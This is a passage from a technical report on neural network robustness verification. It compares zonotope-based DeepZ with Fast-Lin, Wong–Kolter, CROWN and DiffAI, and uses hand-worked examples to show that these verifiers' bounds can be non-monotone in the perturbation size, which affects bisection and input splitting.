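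The first experiment compares DeepZ, AI2 and Fast-Lin (Weng et al., 2018) on a fully connected MNIST network with 610 hidden units, for ε from 0.005 to 0.030. DeepZ proved as many properties as Fast-Lin and was up to 2.5 times faster. AI2 was slower and significantly less precise than both. DeepZ's running time rises with ε because a larger cube makes more neurons unstable, and each unstable neuron adds a noise symbol.

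A parallel version of DeepZ then verified much larger networks.

| Dataset and network | Hidden units | ε | Properties verified | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, convolutional | 34,688 | 0.1 | 97% | 5 s |
| MNIST, convolutional | 34,688 | 0.2 | 79% | 7 s |
| MNIST, convolutional | 34,688 | 0.3 | 37% | 17 s |
| MNIST, largest convolutional | 88,500 | 0.1 | 97% | 133 s |
| MNIST, residual | 71,650 | 0.1 | 95% | 29 s |
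| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 62,464 | 0.006 | 50% | 39 s |

All the networks in this table were trained to be verifiable, using Mirman and colleagues' DiffAI method, which computes bounds with abstract shapes during training and adjusts the weights to improve them. The 97% therefore reflects the training as well as the verifier, and it does not carry over to an ordinary network of the same size. The drop to 37% at ε = 0.3 may be partly because some of the properties are false.

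Results on networks without this training were mixed. On an adversarially trained, fully connected MNIST network with 3,010 hidden units, DeepZ proved 95% of the properties at ε = 0.04. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training made a fully connected network hardly easier to verify than an undefended one, even at the small perturbations tested (ε ≤ 0.003).

### The same bounds as Fast-Lin and Wong–Kolter

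DeepZ and Fast-Lin compute the same bounds in different ways. Fast-Lin encloses an unstable ReLU between the same two lines as DeepZ, λx and λx + 2μ, but uses no noise symbols. To bound a neuron, it substitutes backwards from that neuron, layer by layer, until it has a linear function of the network's input.

Suppose a later quantity depends on y with overall coefficient A, and the verifier must compute a lower bound on that quantity. Fast-Lin replaces y with the lower line if A is positive, which contributes Aλx, and with the upper line if A is negative, which contributes Aλx + 2Aμ. In DeepZ, y contributes Aλx + Aμ + Aμe. The smallest value of the last two terms is Aμ − |A|μ, which is 0 for positive A and 2Aμ for negative A, as in Fast-Lin. Because the two lines are parallel, both methods also pass the same coefficient Aλ back to x, so they agree through every earlier layer too.

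DeepZ makes one forward pass, while backward substitution starts again for each layer. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) note in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* that the running time of backward substitution grows with the square of the number of layers.

Wong and Kolter derived these bounds from linear programming in 2018. If a verifier replaces each ReLU with its triangle relaxation, finding the smallest possible margin between two outputs is a linear program. Every linear program has a dual, a second optimisation problem in which any feasible point gives a lower bound on the first problem's minimum. Wong and Kolter therefore set the dual variables with a formula, working backwards through the network, instead of solving the program. Salman and colleagues show that this amounts to replacing the two lower edges of each triangle with a single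 line αx, where α lies between 0 and 1. Choosing α = u/(u − l) makes that line parallel to the top edge and gives Fast-Lin.

Jordan and colleagues prove that, at every layer, the smallest box around DeepZ's zonotope is given by exactly the Wong–Kolter bounds. The zonotope contains more information than this box because it also captures how the layer's neurons vary together.

The two bounding lines must be parallel for a zonotope, but not for backward substitution. The verifiers CROWN and DeepPoly keep the triangle's top edge and set the slope of the lower line separately for each neuron. Salman and colleagues report that this flexibility gives better results than Fast-Lin and DeepZ.

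### The limit for single-neuron relaxations

All these methods enclose each ReLU separately in a convex shape, and the smallest such shape is the triangle. Their best possible result is therefore the solution of the linear program with a triangle at every unstable neuron and the tightest l and u that the same relaxation can provide. Computing those bounds requires solving two more linear programs for every hidden neuron.

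Salman and colleagues prove that moving to a dual problem cannot tighten this bound. The dual of the relaxed problem has the same optimal value as the relaxed problem, and so does the dual of the original problem, with the true ReLUs in place of triangles. They call this common value the convex relaxation barrier.

To measure how much the limit matters, they solved the full set of linear programs on a cluster of 1,000 machines, using more than 22 CPU-years. The table shows their results for an MNIST network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons. It reports the robust error, which is the share of test images that the network misclassifies under some allowed perturbation. An attack gives a lower bound on this error, and a verifier gives an upper bound.

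| Training | ε | Attack (lower bound) | Exact solver | Best single-neuron relaxation (upper bound) | Wong–Kolter (upper bound) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.03 | 20.37% | 20.43–48.67% | 65.70% | 75.85% |
| On adversarial examples | 0.1 | 15.86% | 16.25–34.37% | 61.59% | 71.34% |
| With Wong–Kolter bounds | 0.1 | 13.39% | 14.45% | 17.24% | 18.32% |

The exact solver did not always finish within its limit of an hour per image, so the first two rows give a range. In the second row, the true robust error is at most 34.37%, but no single-neuron relaxation can prove it is below 61.59%. At least 27 percentage points of the 61.59% bound are therefore imprecision. Because of the equivalence, the last column also indicates roughly what DeepZ would achieve. Solving the linear programs exactly removes about 10 points in each of the first two rows, but most of the gap remains. The third row's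 network was trained with the relaxation, and little imprecision remains.

A second experiment measured the largest perturbation each method could certify on ten images. On MNIST networks with ordinary or adversarial training, the certified radii were 1.5 to 5 times smaller than the smallest perturbation at which an attack succeeded. The true robust radius lies between the two, so part of this gap may come from the attack.

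### Getting past the limit

The limit applies only to methods that relax each neuron by itself. AI2's worked example, in which the verifier had to prove y₂ ≥ y₁, already lies outside it. A hand calculation with DeepZ starts from v₁ in [−2, 2], so that λ = 1/2 and μ = 1/2, and gives

y₂ − y₁ = 1.5 + 0.25e₁ − 0.5e₂ + 0.75e₃ − 0.5e₄.

The lower bound is −0.5, so the proof fails. The triangle also gives −0.5, because its top edge allows y₁ to be 1.5 at (v₁, v₂) = (1, 1). AI2 obtained the exact bound of 0. Its cut and join act on the hexagon of both variables together, so they can preserve a relation that the graph of one ReLU does not contain. Salman and colleagues describe AI2's treatment of the ReLU as suboptimal, which fits the MNIST experiments but not this case.

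Salman and colleagues list several other ways around the limit. Semidefinite programming, a kind of convex optimisation that needs more computation, can account for interactions between neurons in the same layer. However, the linear program can give tighter bounds when each layer has one neuron. Another approach relaxes a ReLU together with the affine layer before it. A verifier can also use branch and bound, which splits an unstable neuron into its active and inactive cases and bounds each separately. With enough splits, this method becomes exact.

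ZonoDual, the method of Jordan and colleagues, uses DeepZ's zonotopes to get past the limit. It first computes a zonotope for each layer, then breaks the verification problem into one subproblem per layer. Each subproblem minimises a weighted sum of the neurons' inputs and their ReLU outputs over the layer's zonotope. This is NP-hard in general, so ZonoDual divides the neurons into pairs. Each pair's zonotope is a polygon, and the minimum must lie at a corner, at a point where an edge crosses an axis, or at the origin, so the algorithm can check all of these points.

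For the two identical ReLUs, this removes the loss of precision completely. Their inputs form the segment from (−1, −1) to (1, 1), and the difference of the outputs is 0 at the three points to check, which are the two ends and the origin. The verifier still loses the relation between neurons in different pairs, unless it merges pairs into larger groups, which makes the solver slower.

In experiments, ZonoDual produced tighter bounds than the linear program with triangles, but which was faster depended on the set-up. On an MNIST network with 5,196 neurons, bounding only the output took 10.9 seconds using ZonoDual with pairs and 4.8 seconds using the linear program. When the verifiers also tightened the range of every hidden neuron, the linear programs took 2,132 seconds on average, while ZonoDual took 52 seconds using ranges from a faster method.

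The same paper compares several verifiers by the share of MNIST images they can prove robust. CROWN relaxes each neuron separately, PRIMA relaxes groups of neurons jointly, and β-CROWN adds branch and bound to CROWN's bounds.

| Network | ε | CROWN | ZonoDual | PRIMA | β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 layers of 100 | 0.026 | 16.0% | 28.5% | 51.0% | 69.9% |
| 8 layers of 200 | 0.015 | 25.9% | 29.7% | 62.4% | 73.5% |
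| Small convolutional | 0.12 | 15.8% | 52.6% | 59.8% | 72.7% |

On these networks, PRIMA and β-CROWN proved robustness for two to five times as many images as CROWN. ZonoDual's improvement over CROWN ranged from about 1.1 times as many images on the 8-layer network to 3.3 times as many on the convolutional one. All three were slower than CROWN. On the first network, CROWN took 1 second per image, ZonoDual 24, β-CROWN 102 and PRIMA 159. These times are only roughly comparable, because Jordan and colleagues took the figures for CROWN, β-CROWN and PRIMA from an earlier paper.

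## A network verified at a larger perturbation but not at a smaller one

DeepZ chooses the slope of each parallelogram from the computed range [l, u], so enlarging the perturbation changes the slope as well as the range. Sometimes the new slope gives tighter bounds in later layers, and DeepZ can then prove robustness at one perturbation size but not at a smaller one. A network with one input and two hidden neurons is enough to show this by hand.

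### The worked network

Take the function

f(x) = ReLU(x) − 0.75x + 0.02

and read it as the margin between the predicted class and its only competitor. The network is robust on a set of inputs if f is positive on all of it. A hidden ReLU layer cannot pass on a negative x unchanged, so a second neuron carries the linear term. ReLU(x + 10) equals x + 10 for every x of at least −10, which gives

f(x) = ReLU(x) − 0.75·ReLU(x + 10) + 7.52.

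The input to verify is x = 1, so the perturbed inputs fill the interval [1 − ε, 1 + ε]. The output f equals 0.25x + 0.02 for x ≥ 0 and −0.75x + 0.02 for −10 ≤ x ≤ 0. Below x = −10 the second neuron switches off and f stays at 7.52. The lowest value of f is 0.02, at x = 0, so the network is robust at every perturbation size. The true minimum over the interval is 0.27 − 0.25ε for ε ≤ 1 and 0.02 for larger ε.

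For ε up to 1 both neurons are stable and DeepZ is exact. Beyond that, the first neuron has the range [1 − ε, 1 + ε], and DeepZ's slope for it is

λ = (1 + ε)/(2ε) = 1/2 + 1/(2ε).

The slope starts at 1 and falls towards 1/2 as ε grows. The neuron's output enters f with a positive weight, so only the lower line of the parallelogram, y = λx, affects the lower bound on f. That bound is the minimum of (λ − 0.75)x + 0.02 over the interval, which lies at the left end when λ is above 0.75 and at the right end when λ is below 0.75. At ε = 2 the slope is exactly 0.75, so x cancels and the bound is 0.02, the true minimum of f.

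| ε | Range of x | Slope λ | DeepZ's lower bound on f | Proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | [0.5, 1.5] | stable | 0.145 | yes |
| 1 | [0, 2] | stable | 0.020 | yes |
| 1.05 | [−0.05, 2.05] | 0.976 | 0.009 | yes |
| 1.5 | [−0.5, 2.5] | 0.833 | −0.022 | no |
| 1.75 | [−0.75, 2.75] | 0.786 | −0.007 | no |
| 1.9 | [−0.9, 2.9] | 0.763 | 0.008 | yes |
| 2 | [−1, 3] | 0.750 | 0.020 | yes |
| 2.1 | [−1.1, 3.1] | 0.738 | −0.017 | no |
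| 3 | [−2, 4] | 0.667 | −0.313 | no |

Substituting the slope gives the bound as a function of ε:

0.02 − (2 − ε)(ε − 1)/(4ε) for 1 ≤ ε ≤ 2

0.02 − (ε − 2)(ε + 1)/(4ε) for 2 ≤ ε ≤ 11

The first expression is zero where ε² − 2.92ε + 2 = 0, at about 1.10 and 1.82. The second is zero where ε² − 1.08ε − 2 = 0, at about 2.05. So DeepZ proves that f is positive up to about 1.10, fails between there and about 1.82, succeeds again up to about 2.05, and fails at every larger size up to 11.

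Any offset between 0 and 0.043 in place of 0.02 produces the same gap, because the subtracted term (2 − ε)(ε − 1)/(4ε) peaks at about 0.043, when ε = √2. Fast-Lin and the Wong–Kolter method compute the same bounds as DeepZ, so they have the gap too.

### Why the smaller parallelogram sticks out

The parallelogram has an area of 1.25 at ε = 1.5 and 3 at ε = 2, but the smaller one contains points that the larger one excludes. At x = −0.5, the lower line is at −0.417 for the smaller parallelogram and −0.375 for the larger. DeepZ's bound for ε = 1.5 comes from the point (−0.5, −0.417), where −0.417 + 0.375 + 0.02 = −0.022. The larger parallelogram excludes this point, even though the interval at ε = 2 still includes x = −0.5.

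When two nested unstable ranges have different slopes λ, part of the smaller range's DeepZ parallelogram lies outside the larger one's. The lower line always passes through the origin, so changing λ rotates it about that point. The smaller range's lower line is therefore too low at negative x if it is steeper, and too low at positive x if it is shallower. The slopes are equal only when the ratio of u to −l is the same in both ranges. The smaller parallelogram never extends above the larger one, because the upper line is the top edge of the triangle relaxation, which never falls as the range grows.

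An equal slope is the exception. In the first hidden layer, a neuron whose input has centre c and half-width rε has the slope

λ = 1/2 + c/(2rε),

which moves with ε unless c is zero. Almost every unstable neuron therefore has parallelograms that are not nested. This doesn't mean that almost every proof is at risk, because a verifier looks only at one margin, and the extra points matter only if they lower that margin. In the worked network they do, because the later weight of −0.75 makes 0.75 the ideal slope, and the slope passes through this value as ε increases.

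In deeper networks, the effect can spread to later layers. DeepZ computes the range of f as [−0.022, 0.645] at ε = 1.5 and as [0.02, 0.77] at ε = 2. If another layer applied a ReLU to f, that neuron would be unstable at ε = 1.5 and stable at ε = 2, so DeepZ would have to approximate it only at the smaller perturbation.

### Which analyses are monotone

*Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2024) uses a term from interval analysis, "inclusion isotonic", for an analysis whose output bounds for a box always contain its output bounds for any box inside it. This is the missing property, monotonicity as this report uses the term, restricted to boxes as inputs and outputs.

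One argument covers most of the relaxations discussed so far. Let S be the set of joint values that the analysis allows before a ReLU, and let [l, u] be the range of the ReLU's input x over S. The analysis encloses the ReLU's graph over [l, u] in a region E(l, u) of the plane. It then allows each point of S to be paired with any output y for which (x, y) lies in E(l, u). Now replace S with a smaller set S′.

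1. The range [l′, u′] over S′ lies inside [l, u].
2. Suppose that nested ranges always have nested regions, so that E(l′, u′) lies inside E(l, u). Then every combination allowed for S′ is also allowed for S.
3. Affine layers preserve inclusion, so the argument repeats at the next layer, and the final output sets are nested.
4. The minimum of a margin over the smaller output set is at least its minimum over the larger one.

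A zonotope fits this description because DeepZ adds a new noise symbol for a ReLU, so for each allowed x, y can take any value between the two lines, independently of everything else. We still need to check step 2 for each kind of region.

The triangle relaxation is the convex hull of the ReLU's graph over the input range [l, u], so if one range lies inside another, its relaxed region does too. Monotonicity also requires the ranges to be nested as ε shrinks, which can fail if the verifier takes l and u from another method. Suppose it computes the ranges with DeepZ, then solves a linear program with triangles to maximize ReLU(f) − f in the extended network above. The true maximum is always 0. At ε = 2 the second ReLU is stable and the answer is exact. At ε = 1.5 DeepZ gives it the range [−0.022, 0.645], and the program returns about 0.020. The triangle relaxation is monotone if the verifier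 computes the ranges with the same relaxation, as Salman and colleagues did by solving linear programs for every hidden neuron, or with any other monotone analysis.

**Parallelograms with a fixed slope.** Choose a slope between 0 and 1 for each neuron and keep it at every perturbation size. For an unstable neuron, the region consists of the points with l ≤ x ≤ u and

λx ≤ y ≤ λx + h, where h = max(−λl, (1 − λ)u).

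Shrinking the range does not move the lower line and cannot increase h, so the region for the smaller range lies inside the region for the larger one. If the neuron becomes stable on the smaller range, the analysis uses the exact ReLU graph, which lies inside any sound region for the larger range. The argument also holds when neurons have different slopes, as long as no slope depends on ε.

Boxes discard the relations between variables, so they need a separate check that nested inputs give nested outputs. To find the lower end of an affine combination, we multiply each positive weight by its input's lower end and each negative weight by its input's upper end, then add the results. Narrowing an input interval never lowers this sum and, similarly, never raises the upper end. ReLU also preserves nesting because the box rule applies this non-decreasing function to both ends. *Formal Security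 Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* (2018) proves this property, called inclusion isotonicity, for ReLU networks in this way, using the fact that a composition of inclusion isotonic functions is inclusion isotonic.

*Adaptive Certified Training* (2023) extends the result for boxes to feed-forward networks with any monotonic activation function, including sigmoid and tanh. It proves that the certified margin changes continuously with ε and never improves as ε grows.

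DeepZ's non-monotone behaviour comes from a rule that selects a different slope for each range, not from zonotopes themselves. Goubault and Putot prove that addition, multiplication by a constant and the other operations of their affine-form domain are monotone. The table, again calculated by hand, compares the analyses on the worked network.

| Analysis | Bound at ε = 1.5 | Bound at ε = 2 | Bound at ε = 3 | Monotone |
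|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box | −1.855 | −2.230 | −2.980 | yes |
| Zonotope, slope fixed at 0.5 | −0.605 | −0.730 | −0.980 | yes |
| Zonotope, slope fixed at 1 | −0.105 | −0.230 | −0.480 | yes |
| Zonotope, slope fixed at 0.75 | 0.020 | 0.020 | 0.020 | yes |
| Triangle | 0.020 | 0.020 | 0.020 | yes |
| DeepZ | −0.022 | 0.020 | −0.313 | no |

A monotone analysis can still be imprecise. The box analysis is monotone, but it proves robustness only up to about ε = 0.15 because it treats the two hidden neurons as independent. With a slope fixed at 0.5, the bound is 0.02 at ε = 1, where the neuron is still stable, and drops to −0.48 as soon as ε exceeds 1. DeepZ's rule avoids this jump because its slope starts at 1. At ε = 2 DeepZ's bound is exact, so no fixed slope can improve on it there, and only a slope of 0.75 matches it. A designer who doesn't know the later weights has no reason to choose 0.75.

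### Searching for the best slopes

A verifier could try many slopes and keep the best bound. Write L_λ(S) for the lower bound that the analysis computes on an input set S with a fixed list λ of slopes, one for each ReLU. Write B(S) for the largest of these bounds over all possible lists. If λ* is the best list for S, and S′ is a smaller input set, then

B(S′) ≥ L_λ*(S′) ≥ L_λ*(S) = B(S).

The first step holds because B(S′) is the best bound over all lists, including λ*. The second holds because the analysis with fixed slopes is monotone. So a perfect search over slopes is monotone too. In the worked network, it finds the slope 0.75 and returns the bound 0.02 for every ε between 1 and 11, the same bound as the triangle. The argument also works for a short list of candidates, such as 0, 0.5 and 1 for every neuron, as long as the verifier tries the same candidates at every perturbation size.

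Practical methods search for the best slopes numerically. α-CROWN, one of the bounding methods that Boetius and colleagues consider, adjusts the slopes of CROWN's lower lines step by step to improve the final bound. With several layers, each slope also affects the ranges of later neurons, and the search may stop before it reaches the best combination. It then returns a bound below B(S′), and the chain of inequalities no longer connects the results for S′ and S.

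Suppose a search starts from DeepZ's slope and has time to change it by at most 0.02. At ε = 1.5, it lowers the slope from 0.833 to 0.813 and reaches a bound of −0.012, so verification still fails. At ε = 2, it starts from the best slope and verifies the network immediately. DeepZ is the extreme case of such a search because it never changes its initial slope.

A verifier that has succeeded at a larger perturbation can restore the guarantee by saving the slopes it used. If the search at the smaller size starts from those slopes and returns the best bound it finds, the result cannot be worse than at the larger size. For the worked network, applying the slope from ε = 2 to the range for ε = 1.5 gives a bound of 0.02 instead of −0.022. This is sound because any slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid enclosure on any unstable range, as long as the verifier recomputes h. A later section examines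 another possible repair, adding constraints that cut off impossible outputs.

### Certified radii and bisection

DeepZ is still sound. Its proof at ε = 2 is valid and also covers ε = 1.5, because every input in [−0.5, 2.5] lies in [−1, 3]. The network is therefore robust at 1.5, even though the verifier returned "unknown" when run at that value.

The risk is in procedures that call the verifier, such as bisection, a common way to search for the largest perturbation that the verifier can handle. Bisection keeps an interval with a success at the lower end and a presumed failure at the upper end, tests the midpoint, and discards half of the interval. On the worked network, a search over [0, 3] first tests 1.5 and fails, so it discards everything above 1.5. It then succeeds at 0.75, fails at 1.125, and converges to about 1.10. A search over [0, 4] first tests 2 and succeeds, then fails at 3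 and converges to about 2.05. The certified radius therefore depends on the starting interval, even with the same verifier and network.

Both numbers are valid certified radii, since the network is robust at both. But *Adaptive Certified Training* defines the certified robust radius as the largest radius, up to a preset limit, at which the classifier is certifiably robust. If the preset limit is above 2.05, DeepZ's radius on the worked network is about 2.05 by that definition, and the first search understates it by almost half. With a monotone analysis, the radii at which verification succeeds form a single interval starting at zero, and bisection finds its end. The same paper reports that the box-certified margin was continuous and strictly monotone in the trained networks it examined, so for boxes bisection finds the radius as defined.

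Bisection is also safe with a complete verifier, which always finds either a proof or a counterexample given enough time. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras et al., 2026) mentions bisection on ε as a way to obtain a certificate from a verifier, and specifies a complete one. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis et al., 2026) describes the standard search in more detail. A proof at some radius raises the lower end of the interval, and a misclassified input lowers the upper end, since that input also lies in every larger cube. A failed DeepZ proof does not rule out any radius, so a search that uses one to lower the upper end relies on monotonicity that DeepZ does not have.

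Elsaleh and colleagues use the nesting of the cubes differently. Their method, built into the verifier Marabou, records combinations of active and inactive ReLUs that it has shown to be impossible. A combination that is impossible for a large cube is also impossible for every smaller one, so the verifier can reuse the record even if its bounds on the smaller cube would have been too loose to rule out the combination. On an MNIST network, the method determined the robust radius to within 0.001 for 185 of 1,000 images before the time limit, compared with 160 without the records, and it reduced the average time from 316 to 234 seconds. The experiment measures the overall savings and does not isolate cases in which the bounds had become worse.

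With an incomplete verifier, a scan over many values of ε is more informative than bisection, but it can also miss successes. In the worked network, the second interval of successes is only 0.23 long. A scan in steps of 0.3 tests 1.8 and 2.1, fails at both, and gives 0.9 as the largest verified ε. If the scan runs downwards from a large ε, the first success proves robustness at every smaller ε, so those values need no testing.

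The ranking of verifiers can also change. A zonotope with its slope fixed at 1 proves the worked network robust up to 1.08. A bisection over [0, 3] returns 1.10 for DeepZ, which is only slightly better, although DeepZ can prove robustness at almost twice that radius. Averages over many images hide such differences, so a paper that reports certified radii from an incomplete verifier should specify the search procedure and its starting interval.

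### Splitting the input

A verifier that fails on a whole input set can divide the set and try each part separately, which is called branch and bound on the input. The lower bound for the whole set is then the smallest of the lower bounds for the parts (*Fast and Complete*, 2020). According to *Improved Branch and Bound for Neural Network Verification via Lagrangian Decomposition* (2021), branch and bound uses the guarantee that the bound for a part is at least as tight as the bound for the set it came from. DeepZ does not guarantee this if it recomputes the slopes for each part.

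In the worked network, the input range [−1, 3] has a lower bound of 0.02. Cutting it in the middle gives [−1, 1] and [1, 3]. The second part is stable and has the exact bound 0.27. The first has a slope of 1/2 instead of 3/4, and its bound is

(0.5 − 0.75)·1 + 0.02 = −0.23.

After the cut, the bound for the whole range falls from 0.02 to −0.23. The verifier already had a proof here and didn't need to split, but the bound also falls when it does need to. At ε = 3 the range is [−2, 4] and the first attempt fails. Suppose the verifier keeps halving whichever part remains unproved. The parts that do not contain zero in their interior are stable, and DeepZ proves them immediately. The table follows the part that contains zero in its interior.

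| Cuts made | Part containing zero | Slope | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | [−2, 4] | 2/3 | −0.313 |
| 1 | [−2, 1] | 1/3 | −0.397 |
| 2 | [−0.5, 1] | 2/3 | −0.063 |
| 3 | [−0.5, 0.25] | 1/3 | −0.084 |
| 4 | [−0.125, 0.25] | 2/3 | −0.001 |
| 5 | [−0.125, 0.0625] | 1/3 | −0.006 |
| 6 | [−0.03125, 0.0625] | 2/3 | 0.015 |

Every other cut makes the bound worse, but the proof still succeeds after six cuts. The height of a DeepZ parallelogram, −ul/(u − l), is at most a quarter of its width, so the error must approach zero as the parts shrink, although it need not shrink at every cut. In this network, DeepZ is certain to verify any part narrower than 0.08.

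Boetius and colleagues prove the corresponding result for CROWN. They show that CROWN is not inclusion isotonic by giving an example in which a smaller box gets a worse lower bound. They construct a looser analysis that is inclusion isotonic and whose output bounds always contain CROWN's. The width of the looser bounds is at most a constant times the width of the input box, so CROWN's bounds must also converge as the boxes shrink. This convergence is enough to make their verifier complete under mild conditions. The verifier splits the input space until it can bound the probability of an output.

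A one-neuron case shows how this can happen in CROWN. For an unstable ReLU, its usual rule sets the lower line's slope to 1 if u is greater than −l and to 0 otherwise. On the range [−3, 2] the slope is 0 and the lower bound on the output is 0, but on the smaller range [−1, 2] the slope is 1 and the lower bound is −1. Enlarging the cube around a fixed input does not cause such a switch in the first layer, because the centre of each neuron's range stays fixed. On the worked network, CROWN uses a slope of 1 for every ε above 1, so its bound falls steadily. Splitting the input moves the centres, and approximations in deeper layers can move them too.

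The simplest remedy is to keep the earlier bound. A lower bound for a set is valid for every part of it, so the verifier can use the larger of a part's own bound and the bound kept for the set it was cut from. In the first example, the part [−1, 1] then keeps 0.02. In the second, the bound after one cut stays at −0.313 instead of falling to −0.397. This takes one comparison per part and restores the guarantee that branch and bound relies on, but it does not speed up the six cuts.

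The algorithm that Boetius and colleagues use to bound probabilities has a similar safeguard. Once CROWN proves that the property holds or fails throughout a region, the algorithm removes that region from the search and adds its probability to a running total. It never analyses the region again, so the total cannot decrease, whatever bounds CROWN computes for the remaining regions.

Splitting on neurons instead of inputs avoids much of the problem. In the worked network, separating the cases x ≥ 0 and x ≤ 0 makes the ReLU exact in both, and this one split completes the proof for any ε. In a larger network, the slopes of the other neurons could still change if the verifier recomputed their ranges. To save time, Shi, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities*, update only the range of the neuron they split and keep the other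 ranges from the initial analysis. If the slopes depend only on the ranges, this also keeps the other slopes fixed, but it misses any improvement that tighter ranges would have brought.

### Non-monotone analyses elsewhere

The same problem arose earlier in program analysis. Monniaux (2009), in *A minimalistic look at widening operators*, observes that many presentations of abstract interpretation assume monotone transformers, and lists cases where this assumption fails. One of them closely resembles DeepZ's choice of slope. To handle a product x·y with linear expressions, an analyser can replace either x or y with its interval and keep the other as a variable. Both options are sound, but which is more precise depends on what the program computes next. The analyser has to choose by a heuristic, and more precise information about the variables can make it choose the worse option.

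Monniaux also shows that correctness does not depend on monotonicity. To analyse a loop, an abstract interpreter repeatedly enlarges a set of program states until another pass through the loop adds nothing. The final set contains the starting states and everything reachable from them. The proof relies on sound transformers and a guarantee that the enlarging stops, neither of which requires a larger input set to give a larger output set. A feed-forward network has no loop, so its analysis doesn't need the stopping guarantee.

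*Bounding Fixed Points of Non-Monotone Processes* (2026) notes that approximating the results of non-monotone computations has received little attention in programming languages research, and it proves a new soundness theorem for doing so with abstract interpretation. It addresses a harder problem than DeepZ's, because the underlying operator in the speculative program analyses it models is itself non-monotone: a new fact can require withdrawing an earlier assumption. In a neural network, shrinking the input set never enlarges the set of true outputs, but it can enlarge the approximation of that set.

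No one appears to have measured and published how often such reversals occur on trained networks, for DeepZ or for CROWN. The evidence consists of constructed examples, and published success rates do not show how often reversals occur. Singh and colleagues report the share of 100 images that DeepZ verifies at each ε. That share can fall steadily even if DeepZ fails on some images at one ε and verifies them at the next larger one, as long as it loses more images than it regains.

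Reversals may be rare when the cube grows around a fixed input, because a wide network has many unstable neurons. As ε increases, some slopes move towards their ideal values, but others move away and all the parallelograms grow taller. Reversals are probably more common when the input is split, because splitting changes slopes more abruptly, from 3/4 to 1/2 in a single cut in the example above. Both guesses would take little compute to test. At DeepZ's reported speed on the MNIST convolutional network with 34,688 hidden units, verifying 100 images at 50 values of ε each would take roughly 7 to 24 hours.

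## Choosing between a box and a diagonal band: DiffAI

DeepZ takes its slope from the range of each neuron. In the same year, Mirman and colleagues tried the two ends of the slope family, 0 and 1, and two ways of combining them. Their system, DiffAI, trains networks to be verifiable, so it has to compute bounds again for every training image and needs transformers that take little computation. It has four for an unstable ReLU with input range [l, u]:

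- **zBox** has slope 0. It drops the input's affine form and returns an independent interval, y = u/2 + (u/2)e, where e is a new noise symbol.
- **zDiag** has slope 1. It keeps the whole affine form and adds an error, y = x + |l|/2 + (|l|/2)e, so y lies in the diagonal band between x and x + |l|.
- **zSwitch** uses zBox when |l| is larger than u, and zDiag when u is larger.
- **zSmooth** averages the two, with weight |l|/(u − l) on zBox and u/(u − l) on zDiag.

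All four are exact on stable neurons.

### Areas and ranges

The enclosures have the same width, and their height is u for zBox and |l| for zDiag, so zSwitch always picks the one with the smaller area. The table compares the transformers with DeepZ's parallelogram on two ranges. The last column gives the lower bound on y − x for the wider range, where the true minimum is 0.

| Transformer | Area on [−1, 1] | Area on [−1, 3] | Range of y on [−1, 3] | Lower bound on y − x on [−1, 3] |
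|---|---|---|---|---|
| zBox | 2 | 12 | [0, 3] | −3 |
| zDiag | 2 | 4 | [−1, 4] | 0 |
| zSmooth | 2 | 6 | [−0.75, 3.75] | −0.75 |
| DeepZ | 1 | 3 | [−0.75, 3] | −0.75 |

zSmooth's slope is the sum of the two slopes times their weights, 0·|l|/(u − l) + 1·u/(u − l) = u/(u − l), the same as DeepZ's. Its height is

u·|l|/(u − l) + |l|·u/(u − l) = 2u|l|/(u − l),

which is twice the height of DeepZ's parallelogram. The reason lies in where the lines touch the ReLU's graph. The lower lines of zBox and zDiag both pass through the origin, so their average does too. But zBox's upper line touches the graph only at x = u, and zDiag's only at x = l. Their average touches it at neither end and leaves a gap at both. zSmooth's parallelogram therefore always contains DeepZ's, and on a given range it is never the more precise of the two.

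No such ranking exists among zBox, zDiag and DeepZ. Mirman and colleagues state that no single ReLU transformer is best, and the last two columns of the table show why. Only zBox rules out negative values of y, and only zDiag gives the exact bound on y − x. DeepZ has the smallest area but gives neither bound exactly. The right choice depends on the weights in later layers, as it does for DeepZ's slope.

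### How switching breaks monotonicity

zBox and zDiag each use a fixed slope, so each is monotone by the argument already given for fixed slopes. zSwitch changes slope when u overtakes |l|, and whether this can happen as ε grows depends on the layer.

In the first hidden layer, zSwitch's choice for an unstable neuron doesn't change with ε. If the neuron's input has central value c and half-width rε, then u = c + rε and |l| = rε − c, so u > |l| exactly when c is positive. The neuron therefore gets zDiag whenever it is unstable if c is positive, and zBox if c is negative. On a network with a single hidden layer, zSwitch is monotone as the cube grows around a fixed input. On the worked network in which DeepZ had a gap, zSwitch uses slope 1 throughout and proves robustness at every ε below 1.08. zSmooth has the same gap as DeepZ there because the bound depends only on the lower line, which the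 two share.

In later layers the central value itself can move. Every unstable ReLU adds an error that lies above its lower line, so the centre of its output shifts as the error grows. The following hand calculation uses a network with one input x and two hidden layers:

h = ReLU(x)

a = ReLU(h − 1) and b = ReLU(h)

f = a − b + 1.1

Again, f is the margin that must stay positive. Since h is never negative, b equals h. For h up to 1, f is 1.1 − h, and for larger h it is 0.1. The margin never falls below 0.1, so the network is robust at every perturbation size.

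For the input −1, the perturbed input x ranges over [−1 − ε, −1 + ε]. When ε > 1, the first neuron is unstable with a negative central value, and zSwitch applies zBox, which gives h the range [0, ε − 1]. The input of neuron a then has the range [−1, ε − 2] and the central value (ε − 3)/2, which is negative for ε < 3 and positive for ε > 3.

| ε | Range of h − 1 | zSwitch's choice for a | zSwitch's bound on f | zBox everywhere | zDiag everywhere |
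|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | [−1, 0] | stable | 0.1 | 0.1 | −2.9 |
| 2.5 | [−1, 0.5] | zBox | −0.4 | −0.4 | −3.4 |
| 2.9 | [−1, 0.9] | zBox | −0.8 | −0.8 | −3.8 |
| 3.1 | [−1, 1.1] | zDiag | 0.1 | −1.0 | −4.0 |
| 4 | [−1, 2] | zDiag | 0.1 | −1.9 | −4.9 |

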